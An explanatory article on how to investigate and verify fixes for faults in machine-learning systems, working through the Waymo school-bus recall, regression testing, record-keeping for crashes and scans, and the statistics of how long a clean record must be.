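Suppose a classifier scores a patient's scan, the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and a year later the patient learns that she has cancer. The scan is in the hospital's image archive and the report is in her medical record, but the classifier's score may be only on the supplier's server, if anyone kept it. If the software ranked the day's scans, perhaps nobody saved the order. The supplier may also have updated the classifier several times since the scan.

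The hospital can run the current version on the old scan, but a high score wouldn't show whether the old version missed the tumour or flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the flag. The first would be a software error and the second a human error, and they need different remedies. The archived image may also differ from the one the classifier received, because the software may have shrunk it, cropped it or adjusted its brightness first.

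### What to record

NHTSA's requests to Tesla and the gaps in the Cruise case suggest what records a company or hospital should save. An outside body should be able to get a copy of those records before anyone edits them.

- **Input:** the sensor data or scan exactly as the software received it. For a car, the recording should start well before the crash and continue until the car has stopped for good.
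- **Software:** the weights, thresholds, map and settings in use at the time, with a hash of each file.
- **Output:** the result of every stage, including scores below the threshold. For an end-to-end system, this means the planned path and any internal values needed for a replay.
- **Control:** what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel, and separately what the software commanded.
- **Warnings and advice:** what the driver, remote operator or radiologist saw or heard, when, and how they responded.
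- **Time:** one synchronised clock for all of these records.
- **Later changes:** every software update, deletion and edited video clip, with the date and the person responsible.

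## Checking that a repair removed the cause

After investigating an accident, a company usually changes its software, and someone must then check whether the change removed the cause. The natural first check is to run the recorded crash through the new version, as Uber did for the Tempe crash. But the software can pass this check even if the engineers misunderstood the fault, and their mistake then stays hidden until a car encounters a similar situation that nobody had recorded.

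### How a wrong diagnosis passes the first tests

Suppose engineers decide that the detector missed the man with the surfboard because its training images contained too few surfboards. They add 1,000 pictures of people carrying boards and retrain it. In the replay his score rises from 0.41 to 0.80, and the car brakes. But the detector may have missed him because the flat board hid one of his arms. In that case, the retrained network may detect people with surfboards but still miss people carrying doors or large paintings as often as before.

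The replay can't show which diagnosis is right, because both predict that the new version will detect him. Engineers need cases where the predictions differ, such as a person carrying a door, which hides an arm but isn't a surfboard. If the new version still misses people with doors, the first diagnosis was too narrow. The engineers must also keep these pictures out of the training set, or the test won't show whether the repair works on pictures the network hasn't seen.

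A medical classifier can pass its first tests in the same way. If a company blanked out the metal markers in its X-rays, moving a marker would no longer change the pneumonia score. But experiments by Zech and colleagues suggest that the classifier could still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses after the company had repaired the fault it blamed.

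| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of a Waymo software release that changes how the cars predict what other road users will do. It reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a repair in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall, which describes the fault and the repair it has already made |
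| 11 December to 12 January 2026 | Austin's school district records four more violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and that the district then counted five more violations by 20 November. Those violations don't clearly show that the repair failed, because the rollout took until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. The violations in December and January came after the rollout, so old software doesn't explain them.

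Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's statement in its recall query that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

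### Which stage failed

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the August release changed the prediction method, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before that release.

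This was a planning error triggered by a change in prediction. The software had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so a better detector would not have helped. Waymo's repair gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way.

That repair could not have prevented the incident in Austin on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered.

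The worker made the immediate error, but the software had relied on a person either because it could not determine whether the signals were active or because its rules required human confirmation. The NTSB has not published what the worker could see or determined a probable cause.

The Atlanta case may have been different again. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off. The car website GearCrushers reports that Waymo told *Car and Driver* the sensors could not see the lights or the stop sign from there. Waymo's filing dates the first known case of the planning fault to the same day, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and gives no city. If this is the same event, Waymo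 has given two rather different accounts of it.

| Case | What a bystander would see | Reported cause | A repair that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | The car stops, then drives around the bus | Lights and stop sign out of the sensors' view | Waiting until a sensor has a clear view |
| The fault in the recall | The car stops or slows, then drives on | The software calculated that it was blocking the bus | Putting the duty to stay first |
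| Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car stops, then drives on | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | A better view for the worker, or a second check |

A bystander could easily conclude in every case that the car had failed to see the bus. If Waymo had acted on that guess, it might have retrained its detector on thousands of pictures of school buses, which would not have fixed the planning fault or the remote worker's mistake.

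The cause of the error in a video from 19 December is harder to identify. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a car that slowed without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. This looks different from stopping and then setting off again, but Waymo's description of the fault also covers cars that were still "stopping". The old fault could have survived the update, or the car could have misread the bus's signals.

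Waymo also seems to have looked into perception. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company talked with the district in December about collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions." In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked about every stage, telling Waymo to describe how the software detects and classifies stopped school buses, when a remote worker may let a car proceed, and what led to each decision.

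A company can also protect people before it knows the cause. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when the buses run, but Waymo refused. It was more cautious when its cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. It restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes, and began to resume it nine days after the first cars got new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the report, Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the fault could have been in planning, perception or both.

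### Making sense of the counts

Published figures for the school-bus case differ, mostly because they count different things on different dates.

NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles when it opened its investigation. Waymo's recall covered 3,067, and the recall query covers 2,895. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) describes the 2,895 as those Waymo had updated by 17 November. Waymo may have retired or recounted some of the other 172, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference.

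The Austin district's incident count rose from 19 in November 2025 to 20 by 5 December and 24 by mid-January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for Austin later that month. Atlanta's count rose from six in early December to nine in late January. Reports of the recall query in November 2026 still used 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, figures that were almost a year old.

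Waymo's filing lists only the 12 citations that the company linked to the planning fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's first 19 violations must therefore be missing from it. The company may not have analysed them yet, or they may have had other causes, so the gap alone was a reason to doubt that one repair would be enough.

NHTSA's own total is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the public summary lists eight citations from Austin under "other" incidents, a column that excludes anything Waymo reported. The agency also defined incidents broadly, including passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

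"A majority" of incidents after the update does not necessarily mean that the repair failed. Most of the fleet ran the faulty release for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the repair included roughly 35 school weeks. Assuming the same number of bus encounters each week, about four in five incidents would have come after the update if the repair had done nothing. If the repair had cut the incident rate by nearly three-quarters, half of the incidents would still have come after the update.

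Austin's early figures don't show whether the repair worked either. The district counted 19 violations in about 14 school weeks up to 20 November and 5 in the roughly 5 school weeks after that, allowing for holidays. The rate fell from about 1.4 a week to about 1, which could easily be chance.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of people who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. To compare them fairly, the district would need to know how many stopped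 buses each had met.

### Why retraining can undo old successes

Waymo could describe its repair as a change in priorities. Repairing a trained network is less predictable, because retraining it on pictures of people with surfboards can also change how it scores cyclists and prams. An error that the retrained network makes but the old version did not is called a *regression*.

An average can hide regressions. Suppose testers run the old and new versions of a detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians.

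| | New version finds them | New version misses them |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version found them (9,700)** | 9,620 | 80 |
| **Old version missed them (300)** | 180 | 120 |

The miss rate has fallen from 3% to 2%, but the new version misses 80 people whom the old one found. If 40 of them use wheelchairs, the company has made its cars more dangerous for wheelchair users, who had been safe.

A *regression test* reruns the cases that the old version handled correctly, and engineers then examine each one that the new version gets wrong. They usually add every new incident to the test cases. They can reduce these new errors by starting from the old weights, training in small steps and mixing old pictures with the new ones, but a network that changes too little may keep the original fault.

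Some gains and losses come from chance differences between training runs, so engineers should also retrain several times without the surfboard pictures. If the man's score still rises, the pictures did not cause the rise.

Ordinary software can regress too. Waymo's filing describes an example, though it doesn't state whether the change in prediction involved retraining. The feature for priority vehicles was in the cars before August and became dangerous when another part of the software changed. A regression test would have needed to run until the bus retracted its stop arm, because the faulty version would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped.

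Companies can limit the harm from errors their tests miss by releasing an update to a few cars first. Cars with the old and new versions then drive at the same time, in the same weather and traffic, so engineers can compare them fairly. But violations are so rare that a 12-day rollout like Waymo's will seldom show a difference.

A company may learn more quickly by monitoring the suspected mechanism. Waymo's engineers could count how often the software calculates that a car is blocking a stopped school bus, which may well happen more often than an illegal pass. If the count stays high in updated cars, the software is still making the wrong prediction, even if the new priorities keep the cars from acting on it.

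Waymo's monitoring found the first known case without a citation, and a rise in such events led its engineers to the fault in October. But about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the rollout.

### Letting one model diagnose another

*CorrectAD* (2025) describes a system meant to automate the whole repair of end-to-end driving networks. When a network fails in a test scene, a second model analyzes the failure and outputs a possible cause and a description of the training data needed. A video generator then produces matching, labeled driving scenes, and the system retrains the driving network on them.

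Its developers report that it corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and 49.8% on a harder collection of their own. Collision rates fell by 39% and 27% respectively. These gains are useful, especially for rare situations that would take a long time to film, but many failures remain. If "failures" and "collisions" refer to the same events, the repair also caused some new collisions, because correcting 62.5% of 100 collisions on nuScenes would leave about 38, while a 39% fall leaves 61. The two measures may differ, so this gap is only a reason to check for new collisions.

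Extra training data can raise a network's score even if the data was chosen for the wrong reason, so a better score after retraining doesn't show that the guessed cause was right. A fair control would be to retrain the network on the same number of generated scenes, made from causes picked at random. If the score improved as much, the diagnosis would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

The greater danger is that the models share a blind spot. Suppose a car misses a worker in reflective clothing, and the diagnosing model attributes the miss to darkness. The generator then produces a thousand night scenes with workers in ordinary clothes, and the retrained network detects them all. If the engineers test it only on more scenes from the same generator, it will do very well, and they will release a car that still can't detect the worker. The diagnosing model's written account is a post-hoc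 explanation from another opaque network, so engineers should treat it as a hypothesis even if it sounds convincing. They should test the repaired car on real recordings and on real people in reflective clothing.

### How long a clean record has to be

A useless repair can look successful for a while if the fault was already rare. Suppose cars illegally passed one in every 10,000 stopped school buses they met. The table shows the chance of recording no illegal passes after a useless repair.

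| Bus encounters since the repair | Repair did nothing | Repair halved the rate | Repair cut the rate by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

By the 3/*n* rule used for certification, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation to claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate has fallen at all. To claim that it has fallen by 90%, the company needs about 300,000. If one violation occurs during the test, the company needs about 47,000 encounters, instead of 30,000, to claim any fall.

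Short trials are therefore poor evidence that a repair worked. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Even if each car had passed a bus every two minutes, there would have been only 240 encounters. At the old rate of one violation per 10,000 encounters, the cars would have had about a 98% chance of completing them all without a violation. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed the trial. Such a trial can still be useful for studying different kinds of bus lights.

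Waymo has enough traffic for a much better check. Its safety chief mentioned "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 3,000 a week, the roughly 22 school weeks between mid-March and early November 2026 would include about 66,000 encounters. If none involved a violation, the violation rate would very probably be below one in 22,000.

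However, Waymo reported only that it had received no citations, and a car can commit a violation without being cited. In Austin, a citation requires that a camera on the bus record the car, a contractor select the footage, and the district's police agree that it shows an offence. All of Austin's 519 buses had such cameras, but buses elsewhere may not. If only a tenth of the 66,000 encounters involved a bus with a camera, the lack of citations would show only that the rate is below about one in 2,200.

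A clean record since March would be evidence that the software Waymo has used since then works. It wouldn't show that the November update worked, because violations continued after that update and Waymo says it has made further improvements. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had met. With those counts and a list of the later incidents sorted by cause, the agency could work out whether the November update failed or fixed one of several faults.
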